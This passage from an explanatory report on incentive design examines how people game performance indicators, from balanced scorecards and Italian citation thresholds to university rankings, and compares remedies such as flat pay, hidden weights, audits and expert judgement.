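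Gagne and colleagues overstated their result when they concluded that they had refuted the earlier claim, because their experiment also changed the task. Each student saw two divisions that had done equally well against their targets, whereas Lipe and Salterio's scorecards had favoured one division over the other. If the bias comes from comparing divisions, removing the differences between them should weaken it. The students had also read Kaplan and Norton's article, discussed the scorecard and practised building one.

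The two results are compatible if evaluators find it hard to interpret a unique measure until it misses its target. Few people know whether a mystery shopper rating of 88 or 91 is good for a chain of teen clothing shops, but anyone can see that 66 is below a target of 82.

Training may also reduce the bias. In a master's thesis, *Common Measure Bias in the Balanced Scorecard*, Grevinga (2013) tested 207 undergraduates who had learned to use and design scorecards. They used both common and unique measures, and paid more attention to the unique ones when they scored each measure separately. Yet Kang and Fredin (2012), in *The balanced scorecard*, found the bias again and described their study as one of many to do so. Together, the experiments suggest that evaluators do tend to favor common measures, but that training or an obvious failure can overcome this tendency. Most participants were students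 rating fictional managers, so the experiments can't show how strong the tendency is in firms.

### The bank that dropped its scorecard

In a firm, supervisors know the people they rate and may have their own reasons for favouring some of them. In a 2003 paper, Christopher Ittner, David Larcker and Marshall Meyer followed a scorecard used for bonuses at a large international retail bank over several years. The plan let supervisors decide how to weight the measures. According to a summary by Martin, the supervisors ignored some measures, added factors that were not on the scorecard, and changed their criteria from one period to the next.

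Supervisors put more weight on financial measures than on the rest. They gave non-financial measures that predict later profits no more weight than less predictive ones, although economic theory suggests that a bank should pay special attention to the predictive measures. They gave more weight to measures with targets than to those without, which fits the strong reaction to missed targets in Gagne and colleagues' experiment. They also preferred objective figures to subjective ones among the financial and customer measures, but not among measures of strategy.

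Employees complained of favouritism, and the bank eventually abandoned the scorecard. The complaints don't prove that supervisors were unfair, since some of the outside factors they considered may have been valid. A supervisor might know, for instance, that roadworks had kept customers away from a branch. But an employee whose bonus fell couldn't tell whether a supervisor had made a fair allowance for a colleague or simply favoured them.

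A preference for financial measures is a different bias from a preference for measures common to all divisions, but in most firms the two would reinforce each other, because every division reports profit and sales. Evidence from one bank can't show how often supervisors use scorecards this way. Ittner, Larcker and Randall (2003), in *Performance Implications of Strategic Performance Measurement in Financial Services Firms*, found that firms using scorecards were more satisfied with their measurement systems but performed hardly any better economically. This could be because supervisors overlooked half of the measures or because the measures were badly chosen.

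### What an ignored measure does to incentives

Suppose a firm wants all 16 measures on RadWear's scorecard to count equally, with each scored out of 100. The manager can spend the next month raising either the score for new stores by 10 points or the score for return on sales by 5. Under equal weights, the new stores would add 10/16, or 0.63 points, to his overall rating, and the return on sales would add 0.31. If his superiors average only the eight common measures, the new stores add nothing and the return on sales adds 5/8, or 0.63. Once he knows this, he has a reason to neglect the division's strategy, even though the firm measures it and says it matters.

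The effects of neglecting unique measures may take years to appear in the results. According to Gagne and colleagues, Lipe and Salterio pointed out that unique measures tend to be leading indicators, which move before profits do, while common measures tend to lag. They also expected managers who see unique measures ignored in evaluations to ignore them when making decisions.

A measure that evaluators overlook can do more harm than one left off the scorecard if the employer relies on it as a safeguard. The school district could safely give the coachable essay mark a weight of 1 only because it also deducted points for memorized passages. If the officials who rate teachers overlook those passages, the teacher coaches freely and the surplus falls from 1.0 to −1.0. A district that knew it had no safeguard would have kept the weight at 1/5 and had a surplus of 0.6.

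These losses depend on the agent working out which measures count. The laboratory studies did not test this because their managers were fictional, but real managers who see a few rounds of ratings and bonuses can probably make a good guess. The students in Grevinga's study allocated bonuses and promotions in line with their ratings, so a measure that doesn't affect the rating is unlikely to affect pay. England's ambulance services reported much faster responses once their eight-minute target counted towards the star ratings.

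Because the criteria changed, people at the bank would have found it harder to learn what counted. That might have discouraged them from concentrating on a few measures, but it also meant they could be judged on work they had been given no reason to do.

If evaluators notice unique measures mainly when results fall short of target, as Gagne and colleagues' experiment tentatively suggests, managers will learn to meet those targets but not to exceed them. The RadWear manager would then make sure that new stores reached their target share of sales and put the rest of his effort into return on sales, where his superiors notice even small gains.

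## How have researchers and universities gamed bibliometric thresholds?

A 2010 reform in Italy required anyone who wanted to become an associate or full professor to first obtain a national scientific qualification, the *Abilitazione Scientifica Nazionale*. In the sciences, committees could not qualify candidates whose bibliometric indicators (counts of publications and citations) fell below national thresholds, apart from some exceptions in the first round.

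Baccini, De Nicolao and Petrovich (2019), in *Citation gaming induced by bibliometric evaluation*, describe the rules. For the natural sciences, medicine and engineering there were three indicators:

- the number of journal articles;
- the number of citations they had received;
- the h-index, which is the largest number h such that h of the candidate's articles have at least h citations each.

The national evaluation agency, ANVUR, originally set each threshold at the median for professors already in the grade. A candidate for a full professorship therefore had to outscore half of the current full professors on at least two of the three indicators. A committee of five then made the decision. Committee members had to pass thresholds of their own, so senior professors also had a reason to pay attention to their own scores.

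ANVUR recalculated the thresholds for each round, and its citation counts included self-citations. In the humanities and most social sciences, the indicators counted books and articles but not citations.

### Three counts and one trick

Requiring two passes out of three gives some protection against luck. Suppose a weak candidate has a 20 percent chance of passing each threshold. If the three results are independent, her chance of passing at least two is 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³, or 10.4 percent. If she always passes all three or fails all three, it is 20 percent, the same as with one indicator. The Italian indicators were substantially correlated, because someone who publishes more usually collects more citations, and the h-index is calculated from citations.

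They gave even less protection against gaming. Suppose the thresholds are 30 articles, 300 citations and an h-index of 10. A candidate has 20 articles and 297 citations. Eight articles have more than ten citations each, the ninth has nine and the tenth has eight, so her h-index is 9. She then publishes two more articles, one citing her ninth and tenth most-cited articles and the other citing the tenth again. These three self-citations bring her to 300 citations and an h-index of 10.

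| Indicator | Threshold | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles | 30 | 20 | 22 |
| Citations | 300 | 297 | 300 |
| h-index | 10 | 9 | 10 |

Three references have taken the candidate from failing every threshold to passing two, which is enough under the rule. She is still eight articles short on the first indicator, and making up the difference might take her years. If a panel's rating of her best article had replaced the h-index, the same references would have got her past only one threshold.

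### Did Italian researchers cite themselves more?

Seeber, Cattaneo and colleagues, in *Using citation metrics as part of academic recruitment decisions*, followed 886 Italian scientists in four disciplines from 2002 to 2014. Committees in genetics, psychiatry and managerial engineering counted citations. Applied economics served as the comparison group because its committees did not count them.

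Self-citation did not rise significantly in applied economics. In the other three disciplines it did, and Seeber and colleagues attribute these increases to the new procedure:

| Discipline | Rank | Increase | Extra self-citations per article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managerial engineering | Assistant professor | 179% | 0.85 |
| Managerial engineering | Associate professor | 91% | 0.63 |
| Managerial engineering | Full professor | 43% | 0.55 |
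| Psychiatry | Assistant professor | 73% | 1.88 |
| Psychiatry | Associate professor | 61% | 1.24 |
| Genetics | Assistant professor | 33% | 0.75 |

The largest percentage comes from a very low starting point, about half a self-citation per article. Psychiatrists added more than twice as many.

A single discipline is a weak comparison group, since economists may have changed their habits differently for other reasons. The pattern among individuals is more persuasive. *Self-citations as strategic response to the use of metrics for career decisions* (2019), the journal version of the study, reports a strong increase among assistant and associate professors and among scientists with relatively few citations, who had the most to gain.

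In a much larger study, *The effects of citation-based research evaluation schemes on self-citation behavior*, Abramo, D'Angelo and Grilli (2021) analysed over 15,000 Italian professors and estimated a smaller effect, an average increase of 9.5 percent in self-citation rates. They controlled for factors including the number of earlier papers each author could have cited. The increase appeared in every discipline and rank and varied with how much a professor stood to gain. There were very few outliers, which suggests that many professors each increased their self-citations slightly.

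Abramo and colleagues also warn that an increase in self-citation is not necessarily gaming. Researchers who know that citations will count may become more careful to credit their own relevant work. In the example, the candidate's three references might all be appropriate, and nobody could tell from the totals. *The practice of self-citations* (Peroni, Ciancarini and colleagues, 2020) found a stronger causal link between the rules and increased self-citation in only 10 of the 24 disciplines it examined.

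Self-citation is hard to measure partly because researchers must decide what to count. Many studies treat a citation as a self-citation if the two papers share any author, so a researcher can appear to cite herself heavily because a co-author cites their joint papers. Abramo and colleagues found that one Italian researcher's self-citation rate was 92 percent by this definition, but under 25 percent when they counted only her own citations of her own work.

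### Citations within the country

Two colleagues who agree to cite each other leave no self-citations at all. Baccini and colleagues therefore looked at whole countries. For the articles a country published in a given year, they defined its "inwardness" as

I = (citations from the same country / all citations) × 100

This measure counts both self-citations and citations traded within "citation clubs" whose members work in the same country. It also counts many ordinary citations, so the evidence of gaming is the difference between Italy's trend and other countries' trends.

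The comparison group was the rest of the G10, which despite its name has eleven members. Italy's inwardness rose from 20.62 percent in 2000, when it ranked sixth, to 30.73 percent in 2016, when only the United States was higher. The published figures allow a difference-in-differences calculation like the one for English and Scottish waiting times:

| Change in inwardness (percentage points) | 2000–2008 | 2008–2016 | Acceleration |
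|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 1.82 | 8.29 | 6.47 |
| Average of the other ten | 1.18 | 3.55 | 2.37 |

Italy accelerated by about 4.1 points more than the others. (The preprint gives identical figures for Sweden and Switzerland, which may be a copying error, but dropping either country barely changes the average.) If added domestic citations account for the whole excess, Italian articles received about six of them for every 100 citations they would otherwise have received. Between 2008 and 2016, Italy had the largest increase of any G10 country in 23 of 27 research fields.

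The acceleration began around 2010, slightly before the government announced the criteria in 2011. Gaming after the announcement could still explain the early start, because inwardness is counted in the year the cited article was published. When a researcher in 2013 cites her own 2009 paper, the figure for 2009 goes up.

Baccini and colleagues considered two other explanations. International collaboration raises inwardness, because a Franco-Italian article counts as domestic when either country cites it. But Italy's international collaboration did not rise unusually, and by 2016 it was the lowest among the European countries in the group. Italian researchers might also have moved into narrower specialties, with fewer foreign colleagues to cite them. Baccini and colleagues had no data that directly ruled this out, but they thought it implausible that researchers in most fields would have specialized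 at the same moment, and only in Italy.

The study provides strong evidence that the new rules changed how Italian researchers cited. But we can't tell from it how much of the change came from self-citation and how much from citation clubs, or how many of the extra references were unjustified.

### Objections to the Italian findings

John Ioannidis, who compiles a database of the world's most cited scientists, told *Nature* that the Italian effect was not extreme and could be due to chance or to a minority of researchers. In *The false myth of the surge in Italian self-citations*, D'Antuono and Ciavarella (2019) used his database to check. They found that most of the 2,303 Italians in its 2017 list cited themselves about as much as their counterparts in France, Germany and Japan, with no sign of an alarming increase over time.

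The one anomaly they found was that 48 of the Italians (2.08 percent) cited themselves more often than everyone else cited them, compared with 0.21 to 0.56 percent of scientists in the other five countries. These scientists ranked low on the list.

The data fit a narrower claim than the one in the title. Scientists among the world's 100,000 most cited would rarely need extra references to beat the Italian median, so the gaming explanation predicts little change among them. D'Antuono and Ciavarella themselves thought the effect was probably concentrated among less cited researchers, where Seeber and colleagues had found it.

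They also credit ANVUR with improving Italian research, because Italy had 11.5 percent more scientists on the 2017 list than on one covering whole careers, while the other five countries had fewer. But that comparison doesn't separate the years before the policy from the years after it, so a country whose research had been improving since the 1990s would show the same pattern.

Baccini and colleagues defended their explanation by pointing again to the timing. They argued in LSE's *Working to the rule* (2019) that the anomaly began as Italy introduced the thresholds while leaving researchers free to cite strategically.

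A wider comparison gives them some support. Baccini and Petrovich (2023), in *A global exploratory comparison of country self-citations 1996-2019*, found that country self-citation fell in most of the 50 countries they studied but followed anomalous trends in 12, including Italy, Indonesia, Russia and Saudi Arabia. They attribute the anomalies to policies that directly or indirectly reward citations. A proper test would first classify every country's policies, then check whether any country with similar rewards had a normal trend.

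The Leiden Manifesto, a set of principles for using research metrics, recommends a "suite of indicators" to prevent gaming. Baccini and colleagues argue that Italy's experience shows this isn't enough. Italy is a weak test, though, because the same trick worked on two of its three indicators. Its experience shows that adding an overlapping count gives little protection, but not that a more varied set would fail too.

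Both sides agree that self-citations should be left out of the counts. This would not stop citation clubs, and it might not fully cancel the benefit of self-citation, because citing a paper also advertises it. Abramo and colleagues quote an estimate by Fowler and Aksnes (2007) that each extra self-citation yields about one citation from other people after a year and about three after five years.

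### Australia's publication counts

In the mid-1990s Australia began distributing research funds to universities by a formula that combined graduate student numbers or completions, research income and publications. Butler explains in *Modifying publication practices in response to funding formulas* that the publication measure was a raw count, so an article in a minor journal was worth as much as one in a leading journal, and that many universities passed the money on to the departments or individuals who had "earned" it.

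Butler (2003), in *Explaining Australia's increased share of ISI publications*, reported that Australia's share of the articles in a major citation index had grown by 25 percent in a decade, when pressures on universities should have reduced output. Output had grown most in the weaker journals. Australia's rank for citation impact among 11 OECD countries had fallen from sixth in 1988 to tenth by 1993, and the gap to ninth place was still widening. Butler blamed a culture of evaluation that rewarded quantity with little regard for quality.

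The formula itself can't have caused the fall to tenth place, which was complete by 1993, before the formula had distributed any money. Universities may instead have anticipated the change or responded to earlier forms of evaluation.

Van den Besselaar, Heyman and Sandström (2017), in *Perverse effects of output-based research funding?*, repeated the analysis with longer time series and rejected Butler's main conclusions. They found that the quality of Australian research had risen along with its quantity. The *Journal of Informetrics* published their paper with responses from several other researchers, and the debate came to include Norway's scheme, whose formula gives more weight to better publication channels. *Counterintuitive effects of incentives?* argues that another paper's own evidence contradicts its claim that the Norwegian scheme had worked better than the Australian one.

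A shift towards weaker journals would not necessarily mean that Australian science had got worse. Suppose a country publishes 100 articles with an average of 10 citations each, and a new reward leads its researchers to write up 25 minor results that get 4 citations each. The average falls from 10 to 8.8, but total citations rise from 1,000 to 1,100 and the original articles are no worse. Whether the reward does harm depends on what the researchers would otherwise have done with the time. The 2017 reanalysis disputes even that Australia's average fell, so Australia is poor evidence that paying for publications lowers quality.

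### How universities raise their own figures

Universities are judged by indicators too, in commercial league tables that influence applications and fees. The simplest way to game these tables is to submit false data. Temple University's business school in Philadelphia told *U.S. News & World Report* that all the new students on its online MBA had taken a standard admission test, when only about a fifth had. The programme ranked first in the country for several years. A jury convicted the school's former dean of fraud in 2021.

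Michael Thaddeus, a mathematician at Columbia University, challenged the university's figures in 2022. Columbia had reported that 82.5 percent of its undergraduate classes had fewer than 20 students. It later gave the figure as 57.1 percent, and its ranking fell from 2nd to 18th. Both cases are misrepresentation, and *U.S. News* had relied on the universities to supply their own figures.

Universities can also buy a better score without falsifying anything. The Shanghai ranking, one of the best-known international tables, bases 20 percent of each university's score on its number of highly cited researchers. In 2011, *Science* reported that King Abdulaziz University in Saudi Arabia was offering such researchers part-time posts at about $72,000 a year. In return, they spent a few weeks on campus and added the university as a second affiliation. The ranking's compilers later counted only a researcher's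 main affiliation. In 2023, the Spanish press reported that Saudi institutions were paying scientists based in Spain to change their main affiliation to a Saudi institution.

A single contract can raise several indicators, as the Italian candidate's references could. If the researcher also lists the new university on his articles, those articles can count towards its total publications and its papers in *Nature* and *Science*, two indicators that carry another 20 percent each. Some of these posts lead to real collaboration, so a contract alone isn't proof of gaming.

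In 2025, Lokman Meho of the American University of Beirut identified 18 universities in India, Lebanon, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates with extraordinary growth in publications, roughly tenfold in the most extreme case. The share of their papers with a first or corresponding author from their own staff had dropped sharply. Meho also found unusually prolific authors, dense networks of mutual citation and rising numbers of retracted papers.

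Rapid growth alone could reflect new money and heavy recruitment. The fall in leading authorship is more suspicious, because a university that had hired productive scientists would expect them to lead more of its papers. Meho chose these universities because their figures were abnormal, so his sample can't show how common the practice is.

### Peer review and the responses it provokes

The United Kingdom distributes research money mainly on expert judgement. In the Research Excellence Framework (REF), panels of academics read selected work from each university department and grade it from one to four stars. Some panels may consult citation data, but an extra self-citation does very little to raise a department's grades because the panels decide them by reading the work.

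Departments responded by changing what the panels saw. In 2014, universities could choose which staff to enter. If 12 members of a department produced four-star work and eight produced two-star work, entering everyone would give an average of 3.2 stars. Leaving out the eight would raise the average to 4.0, and the university would lose no money if the government didn't fund two-star research. British family doctors could raise their scores in a similar way by declaring patients unsuitable. Universities also recruited productive researchers just before the census date so that their earlier publications would count for the new employer.

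A government-commissioned review by the economist Nicholas Stern criticized these practices in 2016. The 2021 exercise required universities to enter everyone with significant responsibility for research, and the number of staff entered rose from about 52,000 to about 76,000. Some universities moved people onto teaching-only contracts beforehand, which took them out of the count. Because of peer review, universities had almost nothing to gain from gaming citations, but they could still gain by choosing whose work the panels judged.

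The government paused preparations for the next exercise, REF 2029, in September 2025, and the funding bodies announced a revised plan in December. Research outputs and other contributions to knowledge will carry 55 percent of the weight, wider impact 25 percent, and strategy, people and the research environment together 20 percent. An earlier version gave 25 percent to people, culture and environment, a category that critics thought was too hard to assess reliably.

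### The Italian reform of 2026

The Coalition for Advancing Research Assessment, founded in 2022, wants other countries to rely more on judgement as well. By 2025, more than 700 organizations had signed its agreement, including ANVUR. Signatories promise to base assessment mainly on peer review and to abandon inappropriate uses of the h-index and journal rankings. The agreement still allows "responsible" use of metrics, and each organization draws up its own plan for change, so signing it does not rule out thresholds.

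Italy has now abolished the national qualification. The final vote, on 7 July 2026, was 122 to 70 with three abstentions, according to Avvenire's *Università, la riforma del reclutamento è legge* (2026). Supporters of abolition cited inconsistent criteria, favouritism towards local candidates and constant litigation, reasons that had little to do with citation gaming. Panorama's *Riforma università* reports that the procedure led to over 2,500 legal appeals between 2013 and 2024, and that fewer than 40,000 of the more than 71,000 people who qualified obtained a chair.

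Candidates will instead certify online that they meet the minimum requirements for their field, and universities will choose among them in local competitions. In a competition for a professorship, the ministry will normally draw four of the five committee members by lot, and candidates must give a test lesson. The lesson adds a measure of teaching, which none of the three counts covered and which candidates cannot improve by adding references.

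The minimum requirements could still create thresholds. The law left them to a ministerial decree, due within 90 days of the law taking effect. Avvenire reports that they will cover teaching, research experience and participation in projects as well as publications. According to Studentville's *Abolita l'abilitazione scientifica nazionale*, the ministry will update them after two years and then every five. People who qualified under the old rules can keep using their qualification until it expires.

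## Which designs reduce gaming, and what do they cost?

Smith drew his ten remedies largely from experience of public services. Economists have derived others from formal models, and a trial in Pakistani schools compared pay for test scores with two alternatives, a flat raise and a raise based on a manager's judgement. All these remedies have drawbacks, and some have never been tested in the field.

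### Weaker rewards

The simplest remedy is to pay less for the indicator. In a model by Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1993), in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, a worker learns each day how strongly her effort will move the indicator, but her employer doesn't. On some days useful work barely moves it, and on others a little effort moves it a long way. Let v be the variance of the indicator's response to a unit of effort, which averages one. The best bonus, as a share of the value of a good result, is

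β = 1/(1 + v)

If v is 1, the best bonus is half the value. If the bonus equaled the full value, she would work so hard on days when the indicator exaggerates her contribution that the cost of her effort would cancel the whole benefit. The half-size bonus achieves half the surplus that a perfect measure would allow, but she does only half as much work as she would for the full bonus.

Sears went further in 1992 and abolished commissions in its car-repair shops. It had paid mechanics according to the profits on repairs that customers authorized, and they had misled customers into authorizing unnecessary work.

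The Pakistani trial shows both sides of the trade-off. In *Subjective versus Objective Incentives and Employee Productivity*, Brown and Andrabi (2022) randomly assigned 234 private schools to three ways of setting teachers' annual raises. In one group, every teacher got 5 percent. In the other two, teachers got between 0 and 10 percent depending on their rank within the school, which was based on their pupils' test progress in one group and a manager's rating in the other.

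Compared with the flat raise, test-based raises improved scores by 0.09 standard deviations on a test the researchers gave after the scheme ended. But pupils reported less love of learning and were more likely to want to change schools. Classroom videos showed five times as much test preparation, and more yelling and punitive discipline. The trials in Kenya and India did not measure harm of this kind.

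A flat raise avoided the harm but did not produce the gain in scores. The evidence on pupils' attitudes comes from a survey of the pupils themselves, and each of the two groups compared included only about a sixth of the schools.

### Dividing the work between people

A district could also give drills to one teacher and debate to another. Holmstrom and Milgrom analyse this choice with two identical workers and many small tasks. They assume that each worker's tiredness depends only on her total effort.

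In "Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses" (1991), Holmström and Milgrom find that two people should never share responsibility for the same task. To keep both working on it, the employer must offer each of them a reward, and both then bear the risk from errors in the indicator. Giving the whole task to one person costs the employer less because only that person bears the risk.

They also find that the employer should give the tasks that are easiest to measure to one worker and those that are hardest to measure to the other. The first worker gets strong incentives and works harder, while the second gets weak incentives and a lighter load. If one teacher runs drills and another teaches debate, a large bonus for drills can't draw effort away from debate, because the teacher who earns it doesn't teach debate.

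This model leaves out a drawback of specialization. In the earlier example of drills and debate, a teacher tires faster if she does only one kind of work. When two teachers each do both, the best bonus on drills is 2/7 and their joint surplus is 4.20. If they specialize, the best bonus on drills rises to 1/2, but the surplus falls to 3.25. Drills drop from 2.10 to 1.50, while debate rises only from 0.95 to 1.00.

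Employers also cannot separate some tasks. A builder's speed and care belong to the same job, and so do the quantity and quality of a factory worker's output. Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledge that their model exaggerates an employer's freedom to regroup tasks, and they do not test the result in the field.

### Restricting competing activities

An employer can remove the activities that compete with a task instead of rewarding the task itself. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that banning an activity is easier than limiting it. For example, an office can enforce a ban on personal phone calls more easily than a rule limiting them to 2 percent of the day.

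Suppose an hour of selling is worth $30 to a firm. A salesperson can also do private business at work, which is worth $40 an hour to her at first and $10 an hour less after each hour she spends on it in a week. She continues until it is worth no more per hour than her commission from selling.

- With a commission worth $25 an hour, she spends 1.5 hours on private business. She gains $48.75 and the firm loses $45 of selling, so it should allow the activity and can pay her correspondingly less.
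- With a fixed wage, she spends four hours on it. She gains $80 and the firm loses $120, so it should ban the activity.

The ban also prevents the first hour of private business, even though that hour was worth more than the selling it displaced. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this reasoning to explain why bureaucracies, whose work is hard to measure, have so many rules.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's evidence is again the electronics firms' choice between employees and independent representatives. A firm can more easily stop an employee than a representative from selling other companies' products. But Holmstrom and Milgrom also explain that choice by who owns the customer relationship, so the data don't show that the restrictions matter.

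### Hiding the weights

Jeremy Bentham argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study the whole syllabus if they couldn't predict what the examiners would ask. Bevan and Hood recommended more randomness in NHS assessments for the same reason. Published formulas encourage gaming. Some American law schools cut their full-time intake to raise the median test scores that counted in the *U.S. News* rankings, and others created jobs for their graduates to improve employment figures.

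Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, work out when uncertainty about the weights helps. Suppose a teacher's two tasks are drills and writing, and each has its own indicator. One task is less tiring for her than the other, and only she knows which. Her cost is

½(e₁ + λe₂)²

Here e₁ is her effort on the less tiring task and e₂ is her effort on the other, which is λ times as tiring. The district wants a balance, so its benefit, (δ × smaller effort + larger effort)/(δ + 1), depends more on the smaller effort. A higher δ means that balance matters more.

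If the district announces equal weights, she does only the task she finds easier, even if the difference is tiny. She would be willing to do both if the harder task paid exactly λ times as much, but the district doesn't know which task she finds harder. If the district offers a choice of contracts, a teacher who finds writing easy would choose the one that pays extra for writing, and then do nothing else. Ederer and colleagues prove that no menu of announced linear contracts can get both kinds of teacher to work on both tasks.

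Now suppose the district uses a coin toss. One indicator will pay β a point and the other kβ, where k is between −1 and 1, and the teacher must choose her efforts before she learns which is which. If she has done only drills, her pay depends heavily on the toss. She can insure herself by doing some of both. When she does, the gap between her efforts is

e₁ − e₂ = ln[(λ − k)/(1 − kλ)] / (rβ(1 − k))

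where r is her risk aversion. The table gives her efforts when λ is 1.2, β is 1 and k is 0, so that only one of the two indicators will pay.

| Weights | Risk aversion (r) | Effort on cheaper task | Effort on costlier task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced, ½ on each | Any | 0.50 | 0 |
| Coin toss | 0.2 | 0.48 | 0 |
| Coin toss | 1 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Coin toss | 4 | 0.23 | 0.19 |

The result depends on how risk-averse the teacher is. A teacher who doesn't mind risk cares only about the average rate, which is ½ on each task, so she behaves as if the district had announced equal weights. At r = 0.2, she is still not risk-averse enough to do any of the harder task.

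The district has to pay her for bearing the extra risk. Errors in the two indicators no longer average out, because only one indicator counts. If the errors are independent, the district pays her twice as much for the risk they create as it would with known weights of ½. Raising k spreads the reward more evenly and reduces this payment, but it also weakens her reason to balance her work. Once k reaches 1/λ, she stops doing the task she finds harder.

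Ederer and colleagues show that announced weights are better in any of these cases:

- the district knows which task is cheaper for the teacher, or she finds them equally tiring;
- she is not risk-averse enough to work on both tasks;
- the district cares too little about balance (δ is no greater than λ).

If the district cares enough about balance, the coin toss is the better design when the teacher finds one task only very slightly easier than the other. It is also better when she is very risk-averse and the indicators are accurate, or when the indicators' errors are very small or closely correlated. In these extreme cases, the district does almost as well as if it knew which task she found easier.

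These results apply to contracts that are linear once the coin has landed. In principle, an announced nonlinear contract could do better than the coin toss, but it would be complicated and hard to understand. Hidden weights also don't encourage unmeasured work such as debate, because the teacher's pay doesn't depend on it however the coin lands.

Ederer and colleagues motivate their model with real cases but don't test it in the field. When supervisors at a retail bank kept changing their criteria, employees complained of favouritism. That result is discouraging, but the bank hadn't committed to choosing the criteria by a fair coin toss, so it wasn't a proper test of the model.

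### Held-out measures and audits

A held-out measure remains informative because nobody gains by raising it. If a teacher has her class memorize the words on a rewarded spelling test, scores on an unrewarded test with different words will hardly change, whereas good spelling lessons would raise scores on both.

In Pakistan, manager-rated and test-based raises both improved test scores by 0.09 standard deviations. The survey of pupils' attitudes showed a difference between the two schemes that test scores alone would have missed. In Kenya, the charity's unrewarded exams served the same purpose.

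Keeping a measure unrewarded has a drawback besides the expense of collecting the data. Because the measure contains information about the teacher's work, rewarding it might improve her incentives, at least until she learned to game it.

The district also loses an unbiased measure of the chosen teacher's quality, even if it uses a held-out test only to choose whom to promote. Suppose it has 20 teachers, and true quality and test error both have a standard deviation of 1. On average, the teacher with the highest score will be about 2.6 points above the mean on the test but only 1.3 points above it in true quality. She is still a much better choice than a teacher picked at random, but to find out how good she is, the district would need another test that played no part in the choice.

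This happens even if no teacher knows the test exists. Once teachers learn that promotion depends on it, the test becomes another rewarded indicator, and they have a reason to game it too.

Audits instead make misrepresentation risky. Suppose a manager would gain G by altering a figure, an audit would catch her with probability p, and the penalty is F. She has no financial reason to cheat if pF is greater than G. If auditors check one record in 20, the penalty must be more than 20 times the gain. More frequent checks allow milder penalties but cost more.

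Audits can find misrepresentation, as the spot checks on English waiting lists did, but those checks didn't show how many managers had stayed honest for fear of being caught. Audits also do nothing about effort diversion like the eye clinic's, because the reported waits there could be accurate.

### Rotating the indicators

If people need time to learn how to exploit an indicator, the principal can replace it before they learn. The Kenyan teachers, for example, got better at exploiting the prize formula in its second year.

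Suppose a trick takes a teacher $500 worth of preparation and earns her $300 a year. It is worth doing if the indicator lasts two years, but not if the district replaces it after one. Rotating indicators could also discourage real improvements. A new reading programme that takes $2,000 worth of effort and earns her $600 a year is worth starting only if the rewards last four years. She will still have a reason to start it if later indicators also reward better reading, so each replacement should measure the same goal in a way that the old tricks don't affect.

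Rotation also makes results harder to compare over time. If scores fall when a new test replaces an old one, pupils may know less, or the new test may be harder. A district can use both tests for a year to see how their scores relate, but scores on the old test may already be inflated by then. An unrewarded test that never changes would give a better comparison.

A principal who replaces a good indicator may also lose real work along with the gaming. Family doctors recorded less care after payments ended, though some of that drop may have been only a change in record-keeping. None of this evidence comes from a test of planned rotation, so the case for rotation rests on reasoning about how people learn.

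### Expert judgement

A supervisor can sometimes recognize good work that no indicator records. Baker and colleagues (1994) model a worker who can earn one bonus, β, for an objective result and another, b, for her employer's favourable assessment. A court can enforce only the first, so the employer may be tempted to call good work poor and keep the money.

The employer will pay the second bonus only if keeping the worker's trust is worth more than the money:

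[V(b, β) − V(β*)] / i ≥ b

V(b, β) is the employer's expected profit per period with both bonuses. V(β*) is the profit with only the best objective bonus, which the employer falls back on after breaking its promise. The interest rate, i, converts the difference into a present value.

A better objective measure can undermine the use of judgement, because the employer loses less if the worker stops trusting the employer. With an interest rate of 8 percent and one of the effort costs that Baker and colleagues use, the largest credible bonus based on judgement is 0.56 of the value of a good result when the objective measure's distortion, v, is 2. It falls to 0.08 when v is 1 and to zero when v is below about 0.92.

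In other cases the two kinds of bonus support each other. If an objective bonus alone would not be profitable, an employer that breaks its promise to pay a bonus based on judgement loses the whole relationship. A better objective measure then makes the relationship more valuable, so the employer can credibly promise a larger bonus based on judgement.

Baker and colleagues' main example is Lincoln Electric, a maker of welding equipment. Its workers earned about half their pay from piece rates and half from a bonus based on supervisors' ratings of qualities such as dependability and cooperation. Its productivity was more than twice the industry average, though we can't tell from one successful firm how much of that came from the ratings.

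The Pakistani trial is stronger evidence. Managers gave each teacher four to ten criteria, such as managing pupils' behaviour or helping to plan an event, and rated them with complete discretion. Test scores rose as much as under test-based pay, and the estimated effect on pupils' social and emotional development was slightly positive, whereas under test-based pay it was negative.

The result depended on the managers, whose judgement protects unmeasured work only if they value it. Brown and Andrabi detected no benefit to pupils under the worst fifth of managers. Where managers' goals for teachers put more emphasis on test scores, scores rose further but pupils' social and emotional development suffered.

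Baker and colleagues leave favouritism for future research. Brown (2026), in *Understanding Gender Discrimination by Managers*, studied it with about 2,000 teachers in Pakistani private schools. Men and women with similar measured performance got similar scores when ratings were only for feedback, but women got raises about 20 percent lower than men's when ratings determined raises.

Brown's follow-up survey suggests a reason. Managers rated hypothetical teachers of either sex more highly if their spouse didn't work, but only when the rating was for a raise. They seem to have given extra money to single-income families, which in this setting were mostly those of male teachers. The rating had become partly a judgement of who deserved the money, so it was a worse guide to who taught well.

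Teachers may not notice this bias. On average, those in Brown's survey did not think managers were biased against women. Brown and Andrabi's finding that teachers didn't expect more favouritism under manager-rated pay is therefore weak reassurance.

Better information helped narrow the gap between men and women. Brown randomly chose some teachers to be observed in the classroom about 50 percent more often in the three months before the rating, and this closed more than half of the gap. The extra observations take up managers' time.

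Another safeguard is to use several evaluators. Baker and colleagues suggest that a candidate for promotion at a university can easily cater to one professor's preferences, but finds it harder to satisfy a committee whose members' preferences differ. This works only if the evaluators' biases are largely independent. A committee of managers who all favoured single-income families would reproduce the gap that Brown found.

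### The remedies compared

Flat pay and expert judgement have the best field evidence for changing what people do, though most of that evidence comes from private schools in one country. Held-out measures and audits have a good record of detecting problems.

| Remedy | Response it reduces | Cost | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker rewards | Effort diversion and gaming | Less effort on measured work | Moderate: a field trial of flat pay against test-based pay, supported by models |
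| Dividing jobs | Effort diversion | Fatigue from doing one task; some tasks can't be separated | Weak: a model with no field test |
| Restricting activities | Diversion to competing activities | Loss of some worthwhile activities | Weak: a model and indirect evidence from sales jobs |
| Hidden or random weights | Neglect of the costlier measured task | Riskier pay; no help with unmeasured work | Weak: a model with no field test |
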